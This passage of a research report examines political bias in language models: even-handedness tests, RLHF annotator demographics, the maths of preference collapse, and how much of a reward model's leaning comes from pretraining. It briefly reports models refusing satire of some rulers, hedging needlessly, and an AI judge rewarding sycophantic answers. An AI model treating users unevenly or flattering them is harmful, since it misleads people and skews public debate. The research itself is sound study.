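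The model receives each request in a separate conversation, so it cannot balance one essay against the other. A second model then reads both essays and judges whether they are equally thorough and well supported, and whether the first model was equally willing to help with each. This pair should fail because, although the essays are almost the same length, the second has less evidence and begins by undermining its own case. Even if both essays had included a similar warning, or neither had, the difference in evidence would still count against the model. Its final score reflects its performance across all the pairs.

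On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences at the top mean little, because Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the main grader. The results were broadly similar when Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5.

A high score does not show that a model has no political leaning. Grok 4 scored 96%, yet a later version, Grok 4.3, leaned to the right of the other models on several Swedish issues. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked Grok 4.3 to support or oppose a proposal, it complied 93% and 97% of the time, respectively. It could argue either side on request and still favour one when the request left the choice open.

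The results depend just as much on which pairs are tested. Anthropic's test concentrates on American politics, as did the first version of OpenAI's. The Oversight Board's flyers work like matched pairs across countries, with the same request made about different rulers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far from even-handed in responding to them. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans almost equally while giving much less help to critics of the Chinese or Saudi government.

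### How much is deliberate?

The evidence for design is strongest where the answers match an aim written beforehand. Chinese rules require acceptable answers about the country's political system, and DeepSeek's answers were very favourable even in English. OpenAI wants objectivity, and its model wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study. Musk wanted Grok to move towards his views, and it differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish researchers reached Grok through a developer service and sent it no instructions beyond the writing request, so the difference probably comes from training rather than from the system prompt in xAI's own app.

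Even when a model's answers match its developer's aims, the match is weak evidence that the aims caused the answers. Chinese models learn from more Chinese text, which contains a lot of official wording, and American models also become more favourable to China when people ask in Chinese. The written rules could explain much of DeepSeek's behaviour, or they could add only a little to what its training text would have produced anyway. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

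No company has announced that its model should refuse to satirize the Thai king. Such refusals look more like a side effect of training models to be cautious, or of training text about local laws, than a political choice. The Oversight Board suggests that weak patterns may come from training text and more consistent ones from later training, but it could not test this. Companies could help settle the question by disclosing any government requests about their models' answers, as the Board recommends.

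### Is neutrality the right target?

The case for neutrality rests on scale, since a chatbot may answer hundreds of millions of people. They cannot see how its answers would differ for someone else, whereas a newspaper with a political line is one of many, and its readers usually know that line. If the company's views shape the chatbot's answers, a few executives gain influence over public debate that nobody voted to give them. Neutrality also lets people on opposing sides use the same tool with some confidence, and matched pairs make at least part of it measurable.

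Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study of political figures, argues that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", according to Dolan. Any description of a politician has to put some facts first, and people from different countries will disagree about which choice is fair. Buyl and colleagues add that a government could easily abuse a vague legal duty to be neutral. They prefer requiring companies to be open about their design choices and preventing a few models from dominating the market, so that different outlooks can compete as they do in a free press.

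What counts as neutral can differ between countries. An earlier study with a similar method found that models leaned towards the Democrats on American issues, whereas in Sweden they ended up near the Social Democrats, the country's largest party. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Swedish politics as a whole is further left, with higher taxes and more generous welfare. A defence of publicly funded health care that a Swede would find unremarkable could seem partisan to an American. Adjusting the midpoint for each country would solve that problem but create another, since a balanced essay on whether the Communist Party should continue to rule China could break Chinese law even though it would do well on an even-handedness test.

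These objections are stronger against the idea of a single neutral answer than against equal treatment. People can notice that a model will mock one head of state and not another without having to define the political centre. Competition between models with different outlooks helps only if people compare them, and someone who uses one chatbot for everything will see only one outlook. But equal treatment also has limits, because someone still has to decide which disputes deserve two equally good essays and which have a factual answer, and people in different countries will not always agree on that.

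## Who gives the feedback, and how could their preferences narrow the answers?

There is little public evidence about who the annotators are. Most of it comes from two papers published in 2022, whose surveys cover 162 people.

### The annotators of 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi, 17% were American, and the rest came from seven other countries. The "half" that Lodoen and Orchard report is the 44% who were Filipino or Bangladeshi, or about eight people.

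The group varied less in education than in nationality, and 89% had a university degree. If OpenAI used similar annotators for text-davinci-003, their education might help explain why that model leans towards the opinions of American postgraduates, although graduates in the Philippines or Bangladesh may not share the politics of graduates in the United States.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's annotators all lived in the United States. Anthropic tried workers from other countries but judged from spot checks that their data was worse. Among 115 general workers, 82% were white and 64% had a degree. Among 28 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks, 68% were white and 71% had a degree. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

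Earlier projects had similar skews. OpenAI's annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American, and people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers for Google's *LaMDA* (2022).

Neither of the two main surveys covered the annotators' political views or religion. The surveys show that the annotators were unrepresentative in ways that often correlate with political opinions, but not what the annotators thought about immigration or abortion.

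The papers also report how often people agreed on which answer was better. Guessing between two answers would produce agreement about half the time.

| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI annotators who produced training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| OpenAI annotators who produced no training data, with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers | about 63% |

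The last figure measures something different from the first two, so it does not show that Anthropic's crowdworkers disagreed more among themselves. The second group of OpenAI annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more than those who had. None of the figures separates disagreements about values from disagreements about accuracy, tone or length.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which annotators trained the reward model. They divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices they had been trained on. Within this pool, it made little difference whose ratings trained the reward model. But all of these annotators had passed the same screening, and most of the prompts were everyday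 writing tasks and questions. The researchers say more work is needed on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

The annotators' instructions may have influenced the answers more than their opinions did. OpenAI told its annotators to reward humility, and the researchers suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The same instruction would favour a cautious answer about immigration over a one-sided one, whatever the annotators believed.

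### What companies disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It covers models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, but nearly all its information about annotators comes from the early papers. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards do not describe the annotators. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not publish the annotators' demographics. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but it is unclear whether these included preference data. In later documents, Anthropic says it works with several data-work platforms, which manage the workers.

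Claims about who rates the answers of current models are therefore mostly extrapolations from 2022, and the pools of raters could have become broader or narrower since then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that OpenAI's feedback has become much more diverse because ChatGPT users in 193 countries can rate answers. However, users who rate answers may differ from those who don't, and OpenAI discloses little about its feedback.

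### A more diverse group of raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a more diverse dataset, which researchers built by recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. In late 2023, most of them held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

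PRISM is still far from representative of the world's population. Its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The dataset does include British and American samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender.

People from different places preferred different models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Chance could account for some of these changes, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants also varied considerably. Individuals differed even when they asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists.

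Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to end up with a model they liked less. In the American sample, letting 100 white people choose seemed to give the whole population a slightly better result than letting a representative group of 100 choose, but it left non-white people worse off.

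No model satisfied everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. This supports the claim that people's judgements differ, though not necessarily over politics, because participants rated whole answers, which also varied in style and in how often the model refused. Some of the disagreement may also be noise of the kind Ghafouri and colleagues found in other preference data.

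### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with language models. Chalkidis quotes Meta as writing of Llama 3 that "most of our training data is model-generated". Anthropic has used AI feedback based on a written constitution since its early Claude models. According to Coyne, initial studies found that model feedback works about as well as human feedback, or better, and it costs much less.

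This weakens the argument's first two claims, because annotators' nationality matters less when annotators make fewer of the comparisons. But the preferences may still come from a narrow source. Coyne points out that the written principles are often specific enough to encode some of the developers' own preferences. Earlier annotators may also still influence the result if developers have already tuned the judging model on human preferences.

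An AI judge can closely match people's average ratings and still leave out their disagreements. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support users' control over their own decisions, 468 people assessed 900 answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.583 for agreement with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual people scored 0.320 for agreement with the average of the others. This suggests o3 is a good substitute for the average rater, at least on this subject. But if 65% of people prefer one answer and 35% prefer another, a judge that always follows the average will choose the first answer every time.

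### From comparisons to scores

The rest of the argument concerns what training does with the comparisons, whether people or models made them. A reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each answer a score r. The probability that answer x beats answer y is:

P(x beats y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 means that each answer wins half the time, a difference of 1 means that x wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. In training, the reward model adjusts its scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If a share s of annotators prefer X to Y, and there is enough data, the difference settles at:

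r(X) − r(Y) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

When 65% prefer X, the difference in reward is 0.62, so the reward model reflects the size of the minority as well as the majority's preference.

### From scores to answers

The developer now adjusts the language model to earn high scores. Aiming only for the highest score would make the model exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The goal is to maximise:

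average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The divergence is a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. With two possible answers, let q be the probability that the reference model gives X and p the probability that the tuned model does. The quantity to maximise is then:

p × r(X) + (1 − p) × r(Y) − β × [p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

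The best value of p is the one at which a small change in either direction no longer helps. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives:

p ÷ (1 − p) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × e^((r(X) − r(Y)) ÷ β)

By the same reasoning, when there are more than two answers, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(r ÷ β). DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

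Putting the annotators' share s into the two-answer formula shows what happens to their preferences:

odds of X after tuning = odds of X before tuning × (s ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ β)

Tuning multiplies the model's odds by the annotators' odds when β = 1, and by the annotators' odds raised to the tenth power when β = 0.1. The lower value turns a modest majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

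### An example with two countries

In an invented example, 90% of annotators come from country A, where 70% of people prefer answer X, and 10% come from country B, where 20% do. The pooled preference for X is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. For this pool and two others, the table shows how often the tuned model gives X if the reference model gives both answers equally often.

| Annotators | Pooled preference for X | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
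|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% from A, 10% from B | 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |
| Half from each | 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 10% from A, 90% from B | 25% | 25% | 10% | Under 0.01% |

In the first row, increasing the share of X answers from 65% to 99.8% raises the average reward by about 0.22 and the divergence by about 0.63. At β = 1 the added penalty is larger than the gain in reward, but at β = 0.1 it is only 0.06, so answering X almost every time scores higher overall.

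Recruiting more people from B changes which answer the model favors but doesn't restore the spread of opinion. With half the annotators from each country, 45% prefer X, but the model gives it only 12% of the time at β = 0.1. Its answers still vary somewhat because the annotators are almost evenly split. With 90% from B, the model is as one-sided as it was at the start, but in the opposite direction.

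If 90% of the model's users live in A and 10% in B, the first pool has exactly the same mix, but the 35% of users who prefer Y would almost never see it. Where the annotators come from determines which way the answers shift, and β largely determines how much they narrow.

Combining annotators' votes before training increases the majority further. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair and the company keeps only the majority's choice, a 65% preference becomes 72% in the reward model's training data. If a judging model picks X in 95% of comparisons, the tuned model would answer X 99.7% of the time at β = 0.5.

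### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". In their simplest example, which has no penalty, 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. The first answer gets a slightly higher score, so a model that maximises its score will give that answer every time.

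Xiao and colleagues show that answers would narrow even with a perfect reward model, although narrowing is usually attributed to the reward model averaging away disagreement. In the example above, the scores matched the 65/35 split exactly, and the minority preference disappeared only in the next step.

They trace the bias to the penalty, because it pulls the answers towards a reference model that has its own leanings. Suppose the reference model already gives X 80% of the time and 65% of annotators prefer X. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the tuned model gives X 88% of the time, which is above both figures. If the reference model gives X only 20% of the time, the tuned model gives it 32% of the time. At β = 0.1, the starting point hardly matters, and the tuned model gives X more than 99% of the time in both cases.

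Xiao and colleagues propose rewarding the model for giving varied answers instead of for staying close to the reference model. In the two-answer example, this is equivalent to starting from equal odds with β = 1, so the model would give X 65% of the time. In tests on two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences was 41% and 29% smaller, respectively, than with standard RLHF. Even a model that matched the annotators perfectly would still reproduce any bias in who they were.

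Developers have used values of β far below those in the table. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also observed that models tuned with reinforcement learning typically produce a much narrower range of text, as the theory predicts. But a model can vary its wording less and still present as many political positions.

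### What pooled comparisons hide

The Bradley-Terry formula contains no term for who made the comparison. If 65% of annotators always choose X and the rest always choose Y, the reward model is trained on the same totals as if every annotator were undecided and chose X 65% of the time. A single answer would suit most people reasonably well if they were all undecided, but it fails about a third of the population when opinion is split.

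Developers often don't collect or keep information that might distinguish the two cases. To limit costs, OpenAI had most of its comparisons labelled by only one person each. Bai and colleagues recorded how strongly their crowdworkers preferred an answer, but left out the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equally strong.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the training data, such as an annotator's country. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. With two answers, this is the same as majority rule, but with three it can rank another answer above the one that most annotators prefer.

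Suppose annotators compare three answers about immigration: a case for admitting more people (X), a balanced account (Y) and a case for admitting fewer (Z). They compare each pair equally often. From best to worst, 60% of them would rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40% would rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X, for more immigration | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
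| Y, balanced | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z, for less immigration | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Y, the balanced answer, gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer X to Y. If the model is equally likely to give each answer before tuning, and β = 0.1, the tuned model gives Y about 95% of the time. If the annotators had never seen Z, which none of them ranked first, the tuned model would give X about 98% of the time. Whoever selects the answers for comparison can therefore change a model's stance without changing any annotator's opinion.

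Tuning has narrowed the range of answers in this example, but nearly every reader now sees both sides. Training methods that keep each group's preferences separate would retain the information lost by pooling them.

### When the prediction fails

The formula describes a model that has reached the exact optimum, and real training may stop well before that. Bai and colleagues reported divergences typically below 100, where their penalty would subtract less than 0.1 from the reward. That penalty was far too weak to keep their models close to their starting points, but the models seem to have stayed fairly close for much of the training anyway. OpenAI also kept training its main version of InstructGPT on ordinary pretraining text during tuning, which moves the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the bias, but argue that it cannot eliminate the bias because the model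 is still moving towards a biased target.

The result also depends on the language of the prompt. If annotators in B rate answers in their own language, a reward model can learn that Y wins in that language and X wins in A's. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would give X more than 99.9% of the time in A's language and almost never in B's. Feedback could then create the kind of difference between languages that researchers have measured, while narrowing the answers within each language. InstructGPT's data contained little feedback that could have this effect, because more than 96% of it was in English. In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, a shift learned from English examples also carried over to four other languages.

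Most importantly, the reward model has to score the two stances differently. It may not learn to do this from preference data in which the answers rarely differ in stance, as in the two datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined. If X and Y receive the same score, the formula leaves their odds unchanged at any β, but a small difference in scores can change the odds greatly. At β = 0.02, a reward model that favoured X by 52.5% to 47.5%, perhaps because arguments for X tend to be longer, would lead a fully tuned model to give X more than 99% of the time.

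## Do reward models favour one side, and where does the leaning come from?

Several open reward models score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. One explanation is that they learned this from the annotators who compared answers. But the leaning may also come from the text used to train the language models they were built from, since some reward models lean left even though they weren't trained on anyone's preferences.

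### Left and right statements in pairs

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. For example, one pair consisted of the left-leaning claim that investing in clean energy will create jobs and the right-leaning claim that clean energy subsidies distort the market.

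The researchers ran the statements through three open reward models trained on popular collections of human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in larger models, but the three also differed in training data and methods. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger finished language models also leaned further left on Germany's Wahl-O-Mat.

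Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove subjective preferences from the training. They trained new reward models from Pythia, a family of open base models, to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets, covering scientific facts, claims drawn from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and simple facts written by other models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model gave left-leaning statements a higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left.

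The table shows how much higher the reward models scored right-leaning statements than left-leaning ones on six topics, calculated from the study's regression results. Negative numbers mean a left lean. The two columns use different reward scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
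| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

One weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement on the wrong side, but this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 argued equally well for both. If its left-leaning statements were clearer or more agreeable, a reward model with no political leaning could still prefer them.

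### Political content, style or an overlap with facts

Explicit political content in the truthfulness datasets is an unlikely explanation for the leaning. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and found that about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others was political. They also used GPT-3.5 to search 1,000 examples from each dataset and again found very little. Before training, they removed the political examples they had found.

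Pythia was pretrained on a text collection called the Pile, in which 4.46% of documents lean left and 1.75% lean right, according to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). The reward models could have acquired their leaning from this text, before they were trained on true and false statements. A copy of Pythia trained on randomly assigned labels would have helped to show how much the truthfulness data added to the leaning.

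Style could also contribute to the leaning. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used words like "not" more often, a reward model might score right-leaning statements lower for their wording. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple program on the same datasets, using only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar political leaning on the model-written facts, but no clear relationship on the other three datasets. Style therefore probably explains some of the leaning, but not most of it.

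Such a simple program would miss subtler features of style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models, and warns that they may inflate the scores of answers written in the style of their own base model. This bias is a problem when comparing answers by different models, but is less likely to explain the political gap, because GPT-3.5 wrote both statements in every pair.

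A third possibility is that left-wing positions overlap more with established facts, so training on truth also rewards those positions. A direct overlap fits the results poorly. Climate change is the most obvious topic for such an overlap, but the reward models trained on truth leaned left about three and a half times as strongly on labour unions as on climate, although the dispute over unions depends much less on settled science. The same models leaned right on the death penalty.

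The overlap may be looser than that. During pretraining, a model could learn which opinions tend to go with which kinds of writing, and training on one kind might then bring out the associated opinions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found something like this when they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The model moved right on criminal justice and the environment after training on right-leaning answers, and left after training on left-leaning ones. A stated taste for country music or for pop and hip-hop also shifted its politics.

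By the same logic, training on science questions might raise the scores of opinions common among people who write about science. But Graham and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a much more capable model, and the effect was considerably weaker in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Nobody has shown that this effect explains the leaning of the Pythia reward models.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the goals of alignment training correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, a developer who rewards harmless answers would get a left-leaning model regardless of who the annotators were. This might help explain why reward models trained on human preferences lean left, since some popular preference datasets reward harmlessness. It is a less convincing explanation for reward models trained only to tell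 true statements from false ones.

### Whose opinions earn high scores?

A leaning can be described by whose opinions it matches, as well as by left and right. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) took the opinions that seven open reward models score highly and compared them with the opinions of different groups of people. The main test used 493 of the Pew survey questions from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

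To make the comparison, Elle converted each reward model's scores into percentages:

share of an option = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all options

The percentages can then be used to calculate the Wasserstein similarity score, as if the reward model were a population. A second test used the participants in PRISM, the dataset of ratings from people born in 75 countries, and a measure based on Jensen-Shannon distance.

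How well a reward model matched a group depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the seven models ranked the American groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. They matched people from the South with less formal education best. People with strong political views and members of certain religious groups tended to rank lower.

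This is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference data pulls models towards graduates' opinions. It may also be weak evidence of shared opinions, because the conversion into percentages depends on how far apart a model's scores are. In this invented example, two reward models rank four options in the same order, but model B's scores are ten times as large.

| Option | Model A, score | Model A, share | Model B, score | Model B, share |
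|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1.0 | 33% | 10 | 86% |
| Agree | 0.8 | 27% | 8 | 12% |
| Disagree | 0.6 | 22% | 6 | 2% |
| Strongly disagree | 0.4 | 18% | 4 | 0.2% |

Models A and B prefer the same answers, but A looks like a divided population and B like a nearly unanimous one. Such differences could account for much of the range between 0.732 and 0.930, and could also affect the ranking of groups. A reward model like A would seem to represent whichever groups are most divided, as did the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues surveyed. If several of the seven reward models have scores as close together as A's, they would rank the groups similarly without favouring any group's views.

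Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups. Each prompt included a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the person's answer to it. None of these reliably improved the match with the group's opinions, and most models did better without them. Chat models respond much more to such prompts, as the experiments with Republican and Democratic introductions showed. Developers therefore probably can't make a reward model reflect another group's opinions by describing that group in the prompt. However, the seven reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better.

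### The same preferences on different base models

Comparing two reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different language models would give the clearest evidence of where a leaning comes from. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found such a pair, from the same developer, among the ten open reward models they studied. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured "freedom".

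Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a general pattern. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which relate to pursuing one's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which relate to other people.

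When the prompt asked about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Those of the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models also favoured communion words, but less strongly.

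This difference in values is not clearly left or right. In a second test, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists associate care and fairness more with liberals, and the other three more with conservatives, so each family favoured a mix of liberal and conservative values. The study shows that a reward model's values can come from its base model, but it doesn't directly explain the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found.

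### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues next put the same questions to the language models on which the reward models were built, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and measured the log probability that each model would answer with a given word. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, as their reward models had. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the base models, which had no post-training.

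They also compared the two models using the mathematics of preference tuning. If tuning multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r ÷ β), the reward r can be worked out from the probabilities before and after:

r = β × ln(probability after ÷ probability before) + a constant

The formula can be applied to any two models, even if neither came from the other. Treating Gemma as "before" and Llama as "after" gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. In practice, the ratio can be enormous for meaningless tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

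score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. A token with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 60% in Llama scores about 0.63. A token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a much larger ratio but scores almost zero.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of any word and "Love" the lowest. The researchers repeated this with 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them, and the gap generally grew with model size. These pairings used the instruction-following versions, which their developers had already post-trained, so the evidence that the difference goes back to pretraining comes from the comparison of the two base models.

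### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both, to see whether preference data could remove the difference. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking.

They also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. This was not enough for a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, which preferred communion words even more than Gemma did. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method that deliberately preserves more of the base model.

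Large companies can collect more comparisons than this experiment used. Meta gathered about 1.4 million for Llama 2, so the base model may have less influence on a commercial reward model than on the small ones in this experiment. But Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a comparison rarely differ in stance, so even a million comparisons could contain very few that would correct a leaning on immigration.

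Pretraining may also affect how a reward model handles different languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that a reward model built on Qwen scored answers most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while others built on Llama and Gemma were biased towards English. The paper suggests these differences reflect the mix of languages in the pretraining data, but does not test this directly.

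### What annotators can add

Annotators' judgements can still have a strong effect. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased preference labels about job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured jobs that matched gender stereotypes. Standard reward models learned the bias, and language models trained with them recommended stereotypical jobs more often. The bias even spread to film recommendations. If annotators consistently preferred one side's answers on immigration, a reward model could probably learn that preference too.

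Real differences between annotators seem to have a smaller effect. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares language models tuned on ratings from different groups. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, with a similar difference between models tuned on white and Black raters' ratings. These results concern tone, so they don't show whether the raters' political opinions carried over to the models.

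A reward model can also learn something from preference data that the annotators never intended. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models gave low scores to words for some identity groups, including "Black people" and "Jews". They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If racist answers mention these groups more often than acceptable answers do, annotators who reject the racist answers could produce this result.

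Replacing annotators with a language model brings in that model's own tendencies. Gaebler and colleagues had three models rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gemma still tended to rank sycophantic answers higher, Qwen was close to neutral, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS tended to rank them lower. Each model ranked a different set of answers, which may explain some of the difference.

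The third claim in the argument, that reward models learn annotators' judgements, is therefore true in general but weakly supported for political opinions. A left-leaning reward model is not in itself evidence that its annotators were left-leaning, because part of the leaning may already have been in the base model. To isolate the annotators' influence, researchers could have several groups judge the same answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's judgements, starting from the same base model each time. Consistent differences between the reward models would then reflect the annotators.

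## At which stage of training does a model acquire its stance?

The open models that researchers have examined stage by stage acquire much of their default stance during supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example answers. The base model often already leans the same way, but weakly. Preference tuning with popular datasets usually changes the stance less, though sometimes more than the researchers suggest. Preference tuning can make a mostly neutral model partisan if the preferred answers consistently take one side.

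### The survey behind the argument

The claim that human feedback moves models towards the views of educated liberals goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compares the opinions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and those over 65. The best-matching groups changed with tuning. The table gives some of the similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

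| Model | Conservatives | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
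| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

In OpenAI's models, the liberals' lead over the conservatives grew from 0.001 to 0.038, and the richest group overtook the poorest. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 still gave answers closer to conservatives' views on topics such as religion.

Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, and it still matched moderates and poorer people best. But the base version was 0.014 closer to conservatives than to liberals, while the tuned version was 0.008 closer to liberals. It is unclear how much of that change came from human feedback, because AI21 published little about either version and may already have trained the base version to follow instructions.

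The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble InstructGPT's annotators, who were young and mostly university-educated. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but do not conclude that the annotators caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

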